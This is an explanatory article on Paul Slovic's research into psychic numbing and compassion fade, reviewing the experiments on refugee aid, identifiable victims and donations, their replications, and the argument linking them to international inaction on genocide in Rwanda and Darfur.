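# Paul Slovic on psychic numbing and insensitivity to mass suffering

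## Four ways to value lives, and the role of feeling

Psychic numbing, in the work of the American psychologist Paul Slovic, is the loss of feeling that sets in as the number of people in danger grows. Slovic and his colleagues have argued since the 1990s that most people will go to great lengths to rescue one person, yet respond weakly or not at all to a famine or a massacre that threatens many thousands. They claim that each further life at risk adds less to people's concern than the one before. Their bolder claim is that concern can fall as the number of victims grows, so that a hundred people in need may get less help than one.

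Slovic, a professor at the University of Oregon, came to the subject of mass suffering from studying how people judge the risks of nuclear power, chemicals and other hazards, and why they often disagree with engineers. In 1976, according to Oregon Research Institute's *Paul Slovic*, he founded the research institute Decision Research with Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein. On mass suffering, he asked how people should value the saving of lives and how they actually value it. Slovic (2007) answered with four curves in *If I look at the mass I will never act*.

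### Two norms and two descriptions

Each curve relates a number of lives to the value of saving them. The first is a straight line because, if every life has equal value, saving N lives is worth N times as much as saving one. The second bends upward because a very large loss can destroy a community as well as the people in it. When a genocide has left few members of a people alive, each further death brings that people closer to extinction. Slovic offers both curves as norms, or reasonable views of how lives ought to be valued.

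The other two curves describe how people actually value lives. The third climbs steeply and then flattens. The first life saved matters a great deal, but people will hardly feel a difference between saving 87 lives and saving 88 if they consider the two on separate occasions. The fourth curve is highest at a single victim, begins to drop at two and collapses at some larger number.

In *Scope Insensitivity* (2015), Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues gave each curve a formula. R is the size of the response (such as money donated), X is the response to one victim, N is the number of victims, and b is an exponent that sets how sharply the curve bends. The last column below uses illustrative exponents to show the response to 100 victims if the response to one victim is 1.

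| Curve | Formula | Offered as | Response to 100 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal value | R = X × N | Norm | 100 |
| Group survival | R = X × N up to a threshold T; R = X × N^b beyond it, with b above 1 | Norm | 251, if 100 is past the threshold and b = 1.2 |
| Diminishing sensitivity | R = X × N^b, with b between 0 and 1 | Description | 10, if b = 0.5 |
| Peak at one victim | R = X × N^(−b), with b between 0 and 1 | Description | 0.1, if b = 0.5 |

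On the third curve, which shows diminishing sensitivity, a hundred victims still draw ten times the response that one victim does, whereas on the fourth, where the response eventually falls, they draw a tenth of the response to one. Evidence for diminishing sensitivity is therefore not evidence that the response falls. Slovic thinks diminishing sensitivity cannot fully explain apathy toward genocide, because it implies that people respond strongly to the first deaths and that this response persists as the toll rises.

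Whether the third curve is a mistake depends on the norm used to judge it. Egalitarian morality and most forms of utilitarianism support the straight line. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1996 manuscript, published 1997), express this norm as "a life is a life", meaning that in most circumstances the number of people who remain unsaved should not affect the value of saving the others. Dickert and colleagues point out that the line can guide spending only if each additional person costs the same to save. This is roughly true of vaccines or bowls of rice, but not of a well that serves a whole village.

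The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that one cannot meaningfully add the value of saving one person to the value of saving another. Given a choice between saving one person and saving fifty, he would toss a coin, so that everybody has the same chance. Slovic himself has raised doubts about the upward curve. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), he and two colleagues examined the common view that one large accident is worse than many small ones with the same total number of deaths. They found too little justification for any formula based on the number of deaths alone, partly because an accident is also a signal of trouble to come. The paper dealt only with accidents, so the case for giving extra weight to the survival of a people still stands, but it is a reason not to read too much into any such curve.

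People seem to favour the straight line when they see it drawn. Dickert and colleagues asked 41 people, recruited at the University of Vienna, how a charity should distribute up to 5,000 euros in a village with a food shortage, and showed them every curve except the group-survival one. The straight line got the highest ratings, and nobody chose the falling curve. The same participants then chose between a project that would feed 102 of 115 people at risk of starvation and one that would feed 105 of 247. Valuing each life equally favours the second project, but about two in three of those who answered chose the first. The study is small, and the projects differ by only three lives. Participants might also have wanted to keep one community nearly whole, which Dickert and colleagues accept can be a legitimate aim. Still, people evidently do not always follow a principle they endorse when they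 choose between projects.

### From brightness to death tolls

The third curve comes from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how sensation grows with the stimulus that causes it. In the nineteenth century E. H. Weber found that people notice a change only when it amounts to a fixed percentage of what was there before. If someone can just tell 100 grams from 102, the same person will need roughly 20 extra grams to notice a change in a kilogram. Gustav Fechner turned this into a logarithmic law, on which every doubling of the stimulus adds the same amount of sensation. In the twentieth century S. S. Stevens found that a power law fitted the data better:

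felt magnitude = k × (stimulus)^b

Here k is a constant, and b is usually below 1. In some studies of brightness, b is 0.5, so a light four times as intense as another looks only twice as bright.

Slovic and three colleagues applied the method to wars. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues report that respondents' sense of how great a war was grew with the number of deaths raised to the power 0.32, a much flatter curve than the one for brightness. The 1996 manuscript also includes the claim that a war with nine times the deaths seemed about three times as great, which does not fit this figure. Nine to the power 0.32 is about 2, and a factor of three would need an exponent of 0.5. The flattening is severe with either exponent, but it is not a fixed limit of the mind. When the researchers presented the same totals as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, which gives an almost straight line.

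The exponent measures how great a war seemed, which is not the same as how much people would give to prevent the deaths. Suppose, though, that the two go together. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues compare an intervention that cuts a death toll from 2,000 to 1,000 with one that cuts a toll from 99,000 to 98,000. Each saves 1,000 people. With felt magnitude equal to deaths^0.32, the reductions come out as follows:

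- 2,000^0.32 − 1,000^0.32 ≈ 11.385 − 9.120 = 2.265
- 99,000^0.32 − 98,000^0.32 ≈ 39.683 − 39.554 = 0.129

The first registers about 18 times as strongly as the second, which feels like a drop in the bucket.

Prospect theory, the account of choice under uncertainty that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, includes the same principle. Its value function is a curve that relates gains and losses, measured from a reference point, to how much they matter to people. The curve flattens in both directions, so each further unit gained or lost matters less.

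Which lives count most depends heavily on the reference point. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues treat a rescue as the reduction of a loss, measured from zero deaths. The curve is steepest near zero, so the last lives saved count most. With the exponent of 0.32, reducing a death toll from 1,000 to zero is worth 9.120 units, about 70 times as much as reducing it from 99,000 to 98,000. In his 2007 curve, Slovic treats a rescue as a gain, measured from zero lives saved, so the first lives saved count most.

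The gain and loss readings are easy to confuse, but only the loss reading implies the result that the 1997 paper named psychophysical numbing, in which people value saving a fixed number of lives less when more lives are at risk. On the gain reading, saving 1,000 people is worth 9.120 units whether 2,000 or 99,000 were at risk. In 2007 Slovic drew the gain curve and concluded from it that a larger threat diminishes the importance of one life. That conclusion requires either the loss reading or the further assumption that people judge the number saved as a share of those at risk.

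### Affect and the two systems of thought

Slovic uses affect to explain why people respond to death tolls as they do to brightness. He defines affect as a quick sense, not necessarily conscious, that something is good or bad. The words "treasure" and "hate", for example, evoke such a feeling before the reader has time to think. Slovic argues that information without affect lacks meaning and that people will not use it in their decisions. In his account, mental images and attention produce feeling, which moves people to help. But a number alone evokes no image, and people attend less closely to a group than to a single person.

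Slovic places affect within a wider theory of two modes of thought. System 1 is fast, intuitive and guided by feeling, and it works through images, stories and associations. System 2 is slow and deliberate, works with words, numbers and logic, and requires reasons. Slovic suggests that System 1 evolved to protect individuals and small groups from dangers they could see, and so cannot respond in proportion to a distant massacre. The biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi described the same limit in himself when he thought about nuclear war: "I am unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million."

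Reasoning that all lives are equal uses System 2 and produces the straight line, while the flattening and falling curves reflect System 1. Kahneman held that System 2 checks the impressions System 1 produces, but generally does so loosely. If he is right, someone can sincerely believe that all lives have equal value and still act as if they don't, without sensing a contradiction. The evolutionary part of this account is conjecture. Slovic wrote in 2007 that the whole account needed further testing, especially on how imagery, affect and sensitivity to numbers are connected.

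### Lifton's term and Slovic's

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton coined the phrase "psychic numbing" in the 1960s, before any of these experiments, after long interviews with survivors of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. In a 2023 interview with Michigan Public, *What survivors of trauma have taught this eminent psychiatrist about hope*, he defined it as "a diminished capacity or inclination to feel". Survivors told him that they had very quickly stopped feeling, and the same numbing allowed rescue workers to carry on amid the dead. It protected people, but Lifton thought that survivors needed to emerge from it, at least in part, before they could help to rebuild their own lives and their society.

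Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues distinguished psychophysical numbing from Lifton's psychic numbing. Lifton's numbing was emotional and helped people cope, while psychophysical numbing was "more cognitive or perceptual" and could make people worse at grasping the consequences of their actions. Slovic later dropped the distinction. In 2007 he used Lifton's phrase for the fourth curve, though he noted that this kind of numbing does no good, and in more recent writing he has also used it for the flattening curve and the 1997 results. The fall in concern shown by the fourth curve, which he called the collapse of compassion in 2007, is now often called compassion fade.

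The 1996 manuscript explained the flattening as a limit of perception and expressly contrasted it with a loss of feeling. By 2007, weak feeling had become the explanation. The curve can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because it would look the same whether people underestimated the size of a disaster or estimated it correctly but felt too little. To distinguish the two, researchers have to measure feeling separately, as some of the later donation experiments did.

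### Judging one option alone, or two together

How people value lives also depends on whether they judge one option alone, which psychologists call separate evaluation, or compare two or more side by side, which they call joint evaluation. A shopper who sees only one suitcase, labelled 62 litres, may not know whether that is a lot, but next to a 90-litre suitcase it is clearly small. A scuffed corner puts the shopper off in either case. Features that are easy to judge in isolation therefore carry more weight in separate evaluation than in joint evaluation.

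The number of lives saved is hard to judge in isolation, but a percentage is easy because everyone knows that it stops at 100. Slovic and three colleagues tested this in 2004 with an airport-safety measure. They told some students that it would save 150 lives and others that it would save 98% of 150 lives. The students who read the percentage supported the measure more strongly, although 98% of 150 is only 147. Support fell as the researchers lowered the figure to 95%, 90% and 85%, but even at 85% it was higher than for saving all 150. Each student saw only one version, and would probably have noticed that 150 was the larger number if shown both.

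Appeals for help mostly reach people one at a time, as a news report or a letter from a charity, so separate evaluation is probably more common outside the laboratory. Side-by-side comparison tends to bring judgements closer to the straight line, and Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found less numbing when they made the comparison easy. But comparison does not always help, since the participants in Vienna saw both food projects together and most still did not choose the one that would feed more people.

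## Does a life count for less when more lives are at risk?

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues gave students three questionnaires in the mid-1990s to test for psychophysical numbing. They expected a fixed number of lives to seem more worth saving when fewer people were in danger.

### Refugee camps in Zaire

In the summer of 1994 over a million Rwandans fled to neighbouring Zaire, and cholera broke out in the camps. The researchers asked 54 undergraduates to imagine themselves as officials of a small developing country considering four programmes that cost about the same. One programme would repair the country's roads, one would create jobs, and two would send clean water to Zaire. Each water programme would save 4,500 refugees, but one served a camp of 11,000 and the other a camp of 250,000. The students compared each water programme with the roads and with the jobs, but not with the other water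 programme, on a scale from −6 (strong preference for the home programme) to +6 (strong preference for the refugees).

The small-camp programme scored 0.45 on average and the large-camp programme −0.20. The gap is modest on a 13-point scale but unlikely to be due to chance (p < .01). The researchers then asked whether it was better to save lives in the smaller or the larger camp. About 44% chose the smaller camp, 42% had no preference and 14% chose the larger, although nearly all had just confirmed that both programmes would save the same number. Even the 22 students who said it made no difference had earlier scored the small-camp programme higher, at 0.93 against 0.41, but with so few people this difference could be due to chance (p = .06).

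In the second study, 162 students at the University of Oregon read that a small country could send Zaire a water-purification plane that would keep about 1,500 disease victims alive each day. They judged eight cases, one to a page, rating the benefit of sending the plane from 0 to 8 and deciding whether to send it. The plane would meet 45% of the victims' water needs in a camp of 11,000 and 2% in a camp of 250,000. In half of the cases, earlier aid met only 5% of the need. In the other half, earlier aid and the plane together would meet 95%. The researchers also varied whether the plane's equipment was certain to work or had only a 60% chance of working.

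Camp size mattered far more than anything else. The students rated the benefit at 6.46 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones, and they sent the plane 93% of the time to small camps but 59% of the time to large ones. The reliability of the equipment changed the rating only from 5.33 to 5.67, even though a plane with a 60% chance of working saves 900 people on average instead of 1,500. These figures exclude the 17% of students who thought the plane would save substantially more people in the small camps, since that belief gave them an ordinary reason to prefer those camps, but include the 23% who made the opposite mistake, which should have weakened the result.

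### How many lives for $10 million?

In the third study, another 165 Oregon students played the chairperson of a medical charity. Three institutions each asked for $10 million to introduce a new treatment, each for a different disease. The diseases had killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people in the previous year. On a separate page for each disease, the students wrote the smallest number of lives the treatment would have to save in a year to deserve the money. Someone who values all lives equally should give the same number for all three.

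Only 28% did so. Another 65% asked for more lives as the disease grew, which is psychophysical numbing, and 7% showed no clear pattern. The table gives the median answers of the 65% and the results that the researchers later asked all the students to rank.

| Deaths last year | Median minimum to merit $10 million | Share of deaths | Cost per life | Lives saved in the ranking task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
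| 15,000 | 9,000 | 60% | $1,111 | 10,000 (67%) |
| 160,000 | 60,000 | 38% | $167 | 15,000 (9%) |
| 290,000 | 100,000 | 34% | $100 | 20,000 (7%) |

The students who gave one number for all three diseases gave a median answer of 100 lives, or $100,000 per life. At least a quarter of them would have paid the full $10 million to save one person. Some of them may have been refusing to put a price on life. The other students may not have been pricing lives either. The questionnaire did not tell them what $10 million usually buys, so they could have taken the size of the disease as a hint about what a good treatment ought to achieve.

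The same students then learned how many deaths each treatment would prevent and ranked the three institutions for a single grant. Of these students, 60% (99 of 164) ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, and only 16% ranked them by the proportion. The manuscript's text gives 34% for the rest, which would make the total 110%, but its table shows 39 people, or 24%. If the war-study exponent of 0.32 governed these choices, preventing 10,000 of 15,000 deaths should have felt about five times as valuable as preventing 20,000 of 290,000, but only a quarter of the students put the smallest disease first.

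Slovic (2000), in *Rational Actors and Rational Fools*, attributed the change to joint evaluation. A figure of 10,000 lives, like a suitcase's capacity in litres, means little to people until they can compare it with another figure, such as 20,000.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues add that the first task drew attention to the size of each disease, and the ranking task to what each treatment would achieve. Because the researchers changed the layout and the emphasis together, we can't tell from the study which change reduced the numbing.

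### Good reasons to prefer the small camp

People might prefer to help the small camp for practical reasons, without valuing the lives in the large one less. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues considered two such reasons, which they called the riot and contagion hypotheses. The first is that handing out scarce water in a huge, desperate camp might start a riot that kills more people. The second is that people saved in a large camp might be more likely to fall ill again, because water-borne disease spreads more easily there.

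They found little sign of either. When students in the first study explained their answers, one mentioned riots and seven mentioned contagion, several of them as a reason to help the larger camp. If students in the second study had been worrying about riots or reinfection, they should have marked the plane down most in large camps with almost no clean water. They rated it somewhat lower where earlier aid was scarce (5.27 against 5.73), but no more so in large camps than in small ones. This is good evidence against the riot hypothesis but weaker evidence against contagion, since someone could reasonably think disease spreads faster among 250,000 people however much clean water they have.

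Dickert and colleagues mention another possibility, which neither answer covers. If 4,500 people died, the small camp would lose 41% of its population and might be destroyed, while the large camp would lose less than 2%. A student who cared about the survival of groups could therefore favour the small camp on principle. But this argument works only for someone who sees each camp as a separate community. Both camps were part of a single crisis, and 4,500 people are less than half of one per cent of the more than a million refugees in Zaire, whichever camp gets the water.

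### A flattening curve or a preference for high proportions?

The 1997 results could reflect either diminishing sensitivity as death tolls rise or a preference for solving a large share of a problem, whatever its size. A fixed number of lives is a larger share of a smaller group, so both tendencies favour the small camp.

Slovic's airport-safety study separates the two explanations better. On a scale from 0 to 20, support averaged 13.6 for saving 98% of 150 lives and 10.4 for saving 150 lives. A flattening curve cannot explain this, because it still rises, so 150 lives would be worth more than 147. A preference for high percentages can explain it, and Slovic calls the influence of that preference proportion dominance. The comparison is imperfect, because the students who read only "150 lives" did not learn how many people were in danger and may have pictured a much larger group. Support was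 also reliably higher than for 150 lives only at 98% and 95%. The averages for 90% (11.7) and 85% (10.9) were close enough to 10.4 that chance could explain the difference.

The plane study offers a further check. If 1,500 lives are 2% of the victims in the large camp, the camp has 75,000 victims. With an exponent of 0.32, cutting the number without clean water from 5,250 to 3,750 should matter about six and a half times as much as cutting it from 71,250 to 69,750. Someone who looks only at the share of victims saved would value the two equally. The students' ratings differed by about half a point between the early and late stages, and they sent the plane almost equally often (75% and 77%). Ratings on a short scale can't be read as exact multiples, but the students evidently cared much more about the share of victims saved than about how close the number without clean water came to zero.

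The third study is harder to classify because many of the students who showed numbing seem to have reasoned proportionally and then made a small correction. Of these 107 students, 16 required the same proportion of lives to be saved for every disease. The other 91 required a lower proportion for diseases that threatened more people, though many lowered it by no more than five percentage points. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues suggest that these students picked a reasonable share, such as half, for the disease that threatened the fewest people, and then lowered it slightly for the others.

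The medians, however, fit the flattening curve fairly well. If saving 9,000 of 15,000 people merits $10 million, an exponent of 0.32 implies minimums of about 52,000 and 80,000 for the larger diseases. Saving a constant 60% would mean minimums of 96,000 and 174,000. The medians were 60,000 and 100,000, which are closer to the curve, though people answering in very different ways could produce the same medians.

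According to Dickert and colleagues, other experiments on proportion dominance found that people may choose to help a larger proportion of victims even when this means helping fewer of them, and that making them aware of the trade-off does not seem to change their minds. People may also feel that a donation does more good when it helps a larger share of those in need.

### Comparison with remembered death tolls

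Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues thought that numbing was "ingrained in the workings of our cognitive and perceptual systems". Olivola and Sagara (2009), in *Distributions of observed death tolls govern sensitivity to human fatalities*, instead attribute it to people's experience. They argue that people judge how bad a death toll is by its rank among the tolls they remember, rather than on a fixed scale.

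Suppose someone judges a disaster's death toll by comparing it with ten they remember, which killed 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 8, 15, 40, 300 and 20,000 people. A toll of 10 exceeds six of these and a toll of 20 exceeds seven, so the ten extra deaths make the event seem worse. Tolls of 1,000 and 1,010 both exceed nine, so ten extra deaths make no difference to how bad the event seems. The curve flattens because small disasters are more common than large ones, so most remembered tolls are low.

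If this is right, changing the death tolls that people see should change their judgements. Olivola and Sagara tested this with choices between risks. Someone with diminishing sensitivity, who minds the second hundred deaths less than the first, will choose an even chance of 200 deaths or none over 100 certain deaths. When the researchers changed the range of deadly events that participants observed, the participants' willingness to take such gambles also changed.

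They also surveyed people in four countries. Olivola reported in the British Academy Review (2010) that sensitivity fell more steeply in Japan and the United States than in India and Indonesia, where large disasters are more frequent. The countries differ in many other ways, so the experiment is better evidence than the survey. The experiment suggests that the curve can shift with what people have recently seen, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent limit of perception.

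*The Risks We Dread* (2012) gives a different explanation, based on the size of people's social circles. Participants feared a disease that kills 100 people more than one that kills 10, but feared one that kills 1,000 about as much as one that kills 100. They still rated 1,000 as a larger number than 100, and losing 1,000 euros as more upsetting than losing 100, so the levelling-off in fear was not due to a general inability to tell large numbers apart.

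### The 2021 replications

In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated both refugee studies with 4,799 people across five samples in the United States and Britain. The plane study replicated twice. The study that compared refugee aid with programmes at home produced the opposite result three times, with participants giving more support to saving 4,500 people when the camp was larger. Ziano and colleagues call this reversal psychophysical sensitization.

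The effect size in the table is partial eta squared, the share of the variation in answers that camp size accounts for after excluding variation due to the other factors in the design. It is never negative, so the last column gives the direction of the effect.

| Study | Sample | Effect size (90% interval) | Camp favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid against home programmes | 1997 original | 0.14 (0.02 to 0.28) | Small |
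| | Replication 1a | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.10) | Large |
| | Replication 1b | 0.21 (0.17 to 0.26) | Large |
| | Replication 1c | 0.13 (0.08 to 0.17) | Large |
| Water-purification plane | 1997 original | 0.55 (0.45 to 0.62) | Small |
| | Replication 2a | 0.62 (0.58 to 0.66) | Small |
| | Replication 2b | 0.24 (0.21 to 0.27) | Small |

The original home-programme study had only 54 participants, and its confidence interval almost reached zero, so its result was fragile. But a false positive in 1997 would explain only why later work failed to find numbing, not why it found three reversals. Ziano and colleagues discuss several possible causes, including whether people judge options alone or together, how the researchers set up the comparison, and participants' ideology, knowledge and priority for their own country. Knowledge could plausibly matter, since the original students answered while the Rwandan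 crisis was in the news. Priority for one's own country can't explain the reversals by itself, because it would lower support for both camps equally. It might matter indirectly if people who must take money from home want the foreign emergency to look as grave as possible, since a camp of 250,000 looks graver than one of 11,000.

The two original studies also gave students different figures. In the plane study, each page gave the percentage of need that the aid would meet, while the 1,500 lives appeared in the introduction. In the home-programme study, students read the number of lives and the size of the camp and had to work out any percentage themselves. If the printed percentages cause the preference for small camps, the successful replications are stronger evidence of proportion dominance than of people valuing a life less when more lives are at risk.

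*Valuing life* (2024) still makes the broader claim that a life people would protect vigorously if it alone were at risk "loses its value when it is one of many endangered by a larger tragedy". The replications support a narrower claim that people often undervalue a rescue that solves only a small part of a problem, but that changing how they compare the options can remove or even reverse this tendency.

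## Does compassion fall as victims multiply, and does that explain inaction on genocide?

Diminishing sensitivity does not predict indifference. Even with the exponent of 0.32 from the study of how large wars seemed to people, 800,000 deaths would produce about 77 times the response to one death. Slovic therefore based his 2007 explanation of apathy toward genocide on a curve in which the response eventually falls as deaths increase. He supported this curve with three sets of experiments on charitable giving.

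### Rokia and the millions

For *Sympathy and callousness* (2006), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 to complete a short survey, then handed them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters described and pictured Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali facing severe hunger. Others gave statistics, such as three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi and 11 million Ethiopians in need of food. In an experiment with 159 people, a third version combined the two. In another, with 121 people, half first read a short lesson explaining that people usually react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics.

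| Letter | Average gift, no lesson (121 people) | Average gift after the lesson (121 people) | Average gift (159 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 | $2.38 |
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 | $1.14 |
| Rokia and statistics | not used | not used | $1.43 |

Without the lesson, people gave more than twice as much to Rokia as to the millions. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect, a greater willingness to help a specific, described person than unnamed or statistical victims. Adding the statistics to Rokia's story cut donations by 40%, although she was just as hungry and the money would still go to her. The lesson made people treat the two kinds of victim more equally, but only because they gave less to Rokia.

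Comparing Rokia with the statistics does not show that concern falls as the number of victims rises, because the letters also differed in the picture, the personal story and where the money would go. The combined letter is better evidence, since it kept everything about Rokia and added only the other people in need. The role of feeling is less clear. People who felt more gave more, and this link was strongest among those who read about Rokia without the lesson (r = .55, against .33 to .39 in the other groups), but people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics.

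Maier, Wong and Feldman ran a new version of the study in 2024, with hypothetical donations, and found no identifiable victim effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, the entry on the original study in an online atlas of replications, gives the new effect size as .000, with a 95% interval that reaches only .003. Because participants gave no real money, this failure would not settle the matter alone. But the wider evidence for the effect is weak too. In 2016 Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of only .05, with correlations close to zero in the three studies with the most statistical power. Maier and colleagues reanalysed these results, found signs of publication bias, and estimated the true correlation at about .002.

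### One child, two or eight

The Israeli psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov compared responses to one victim and to several, giving every victim a name and face. They asked people to contribute to life-saving treatment for one sick child or for a group of eight. In both cases the treatment would cost 1.5 million shekels, about $300,000. People gave far more to single children than to the group, and in a separate study they also felt more distress for a single child.

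Kogut and Ritov tested whether donors favoured the single child because they thought the eight families could find the money more easily, each needing only an eighth of it. They asked people to choose between giving to one of the eight children and giving to the other seven, and 69% chose the seven. If donors had thought the group less needy, they should have favoured the single child here too. People evidently care about numbers when they can compare, so a preference for the single child would arise mainly when people consider the child and the group separately.

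In 2019 another team repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments online. The original used hypothetical donations and had a little over a hundred students. The new one had 2,003 American participants, 1,835 after exclusions. When the team repeated the original comparison, neither the number of children nor their names and pictures reliably affected donations, distress or sympathy. The new study capped donations at $5, and the average was about $3, so many people who chose the maximum might have given more to one child or to eight without the cap.

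Even so, giving the same amount for eight children as for one is far from valuing every life equally. That pattern is flatter than the war curve, where eight victims draw about twice the response of one. The replication is evidence against a fall in concern, but it supports Slovic's broader claim that people are insensitive to numbers.

Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues reported in *Compassion Fade* (2014) that the decline may begin with the second child. In one such experiment, which Slovic had already described in 2007, Swedish students could donate their earnings from another study to Rokia, to a boy called Moussa, or to both children together. They felt least positive about donating to the pair and gave the pair the least. How positive they felt also predicted donations much better for either child alone (r = .52) than for the two together (r = .19).

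In another experiment, Västfjäll and colleagues reversed the decline by describing several children more as a single unit. The result fits earlier research Slovic cites, which showed that people form clearer impressions of individuals than of groups. It also suggests that the number of victims matters less than whether people can picture them as a unit.

*Helping one or helping many?* (2019), the largest meta-analysis of compassion fade, combined 95 samples with 13,259 people. It found that people were less willing to help larger groups and gave them less help. But group size had no significant effect on empathic concern, or feeling for the victims. It had more influence on how good people expected to feel about helping and how much difference they thought they would make. So people may help less as victims multiply without feeling less compassion.

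Any bias in what researchers publish also affects the pooled results. In *Compassion for all*, Meier studied online crowdfunding and found, contrary to the pooled results, that projects raised more money when they appeared to help a larger group of victims. These projects may have differed in other ways, but the donors were spending their own money.

### Do people hold their feelings back?

Slovic attributes compassion fade to a limit on people's capacity to feel. In *Escaping Affect*, Cameron and Payne (2011) proposed instead that people suppress their feelings because they expect caring about many victims to be too expensive or distressing. In a preliminary study, participants rated helping eight children from Darfur, in western Sudan, as more costly than helping one (4.47 against 3.31 on a seven-point scale).

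Cameron and Payne then showed 120 students pictures of one or eight of these children and told half the students that they would later be asked how much they would donate. Students who didn't expect this question felt more compassion for eight children than for one (p = .05). Those who expected it felt slightly less for eight than for one, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = .28). Expecting the question reduced compassion for the eight children.

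Two further experiments looked at emotional control. In one, 60 students moved a slider for a minute to show how upset they were about one, four or eight children. Only students who were good at controlling their emotions were less upset about larger groups. Their distress did not rise and then fall, so Cameron and Payne inferred that these students had prevented the feeling from developing. In the other experiment, participants told to dampen their emotions showed compassion fade, while those told to experience them did not.

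In *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (2022), Hagman, Tinghög, Slovic and colleagues repeated Cameron and Payne's first experiment with 1,177 Americans. Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not the instructions mentioned a donation. This was a weak test of Cameron and Payne's explanation, because 59% of people who had read nothing about a donation still expected a request, compared with 67% of those who had read about one. But grouping participants by what they said they expected, or by their skill at controlling emotions, did not produce the predicted pattern either.

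Hagman and colleagues present their result as a problem for Cameron and Payne, but it is at least as much a problem for Slovic's own explanation, because a limited capacity to feel should have reduced compassion for the eight children in both groups. They did not repeat the experiment in which researchers told people how to handle their emotions, and that experiment remains the most direct evidence that people can hold compassion back.

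Help might also fall because thinking about people they cannot help spoils donors' pleasure in helping others. Slovic, Zionts and colleagues (2013), in *Psychic Numbing and Mass Atrocity*, suggested this as one reason the statistics reduced donations to Rokia. In 2015 Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga called the effect pseudoinefficacy. They reported that negative feelings about children people could not help reduced the "warm glow" of helping those they could. The feeling that helping is futile is mistaken, because a meal does Rokia as much good however many other children go hungry. Pseudoinefficacy fits the meta-analysis well because it concerns the donor's satisfaction and does not require people to feel less for the victims.

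### From donations to genocide

Slovic's argument about genocide has four steps:

1. People help others mainly when they feel something for them.
2. Feeling does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, and may shrink.
3. People who know about a mass murder therefore feel too little to act or to press their governments to act.
4. Since feeling is unreliable, laws and institutions must compel action.

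The experiments support the claim that feeling fails to grow as victims multiply better than the claim that it shrinks. But if feeling only fails to grow, people should care about 800,000 victims at least as much as they care about one, and they often go to great lengths to help one. Indifference follows only if feeling shrinks, which is disputed, or if something else prevents people from feeling or acting.

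The third step also moves from donations of a few dollars to the foreign policy of states. Slovic connects the two through public opinion. He cites the journalist Samantha Power, who concluded that no American president had ever suffered politically for indifference to genocide. He also argues that inaction has recurred under very different leaders, from Franklin Roosevelt during the Holocaust to Bill Clinton during the killings in Rwanda, and so probably has a psychological cause. But recurrence is weak evidence for this, because governments also have lasting political reasons to avoid costly interventions.

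### Rwanda, Darfur and the tsunami

In Rwanda in 1994, about 800,000 people were murdered in 100 days. Ignorance does not explain the lack of response. According to a review that Slovic quotes, American military intelligence had satellite photographs of massacre sites two days into the killing. Roméo Dallaire, the United Nations commander in Rwanda, believed that 5,500 reinforcements could have saved tens of thousands of lives if they had arrived promptly.

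The idea that compassion falls as victims multiply does not fit the timing of the inaction on Rwanda well. Concern should be greatest when there are few victims, yet the Security Council cut the peacekeeping force from 2,500 to 270 in the early weeks of the genocide. The UN Secretary-General asked for a significant force a week later, when the death toll had reached about 200,000. Slovic could reply that the outside world never saw the first victims as individuals. In that case, the problem would lie more in news coverage and imagery than in the number of victims.

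Coverage of the killings in Darfur was thin at first. In all of 2004, the nightly news covered them for 18 minutes on ABC, five on NBC and three on CBS. But information and images later became plentiful. In a draft for a law seminar at New York University, included in IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), Slovic describes how Brian Steidle, a former Marine captain, brought back hundreds of photographs of atrocities, convinced that they would bring troops to stop the killing. Steidle showed them in a book, a film and testimony to Congress, but little happened.

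The same draft reports that in September 2004 the American Secretary of State, Colin Powell, concluded that Sudan's government and its allied militias were responsible for genocide, but added that "no new action is dictated by this determination". It also reports that some permanent members of the Security Council repeatedly vetoed or weakened resolutions to halt the bloodshed. A more sympathetic public might have pressed its own government to act, but it could not have overridden another country's veto.

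The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed more than 200,000 people, and private donors gave over $1 billion. Slovic uses this response to show that people can care about distant strangers, and credits vivid news reports and stories of individual victims. If he is right, a huge death toll does not by itself stop people from helping. But tsunami donors could help by paying for food and shelter, while stopping a massacre may require a government to send soldiers against the people responsible. Comparing the tsunami with Darfur therefore can't isolate the effect of psychic numbing.

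### Security and the prominence effect

Slovic accepts that the political causes of inaction are "rather well known" and says he is describing the psychology that allows politics to override morality. He argues that fear of military casualties cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States also failed to take fairly safe steps, such as bombing the Rwandan radio stations that were coordinating the slaughter. But governments have other motives. When Iraq attacked its Kurdish population in the 1980s, the Reagan administration sided with Saddam Hussein for economic and political reasons. Leaders with such reasons might have stayed out even if they had felt great compassion for the victims.

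Slovic's later explanation gives these motives a larger role. In 1988 he, Amos Tversky and Shmuel Sattath described the prominence effect, the tendency to let the most important or most easily defended attribute decide a choice at the expense of other values one professes. This makes a hard decision easy because the person no longer notices the conflict between values. For example, a voter who chooses a candidate solely for a position on immigration may ignore the candidate's other plans that would harm the voter.

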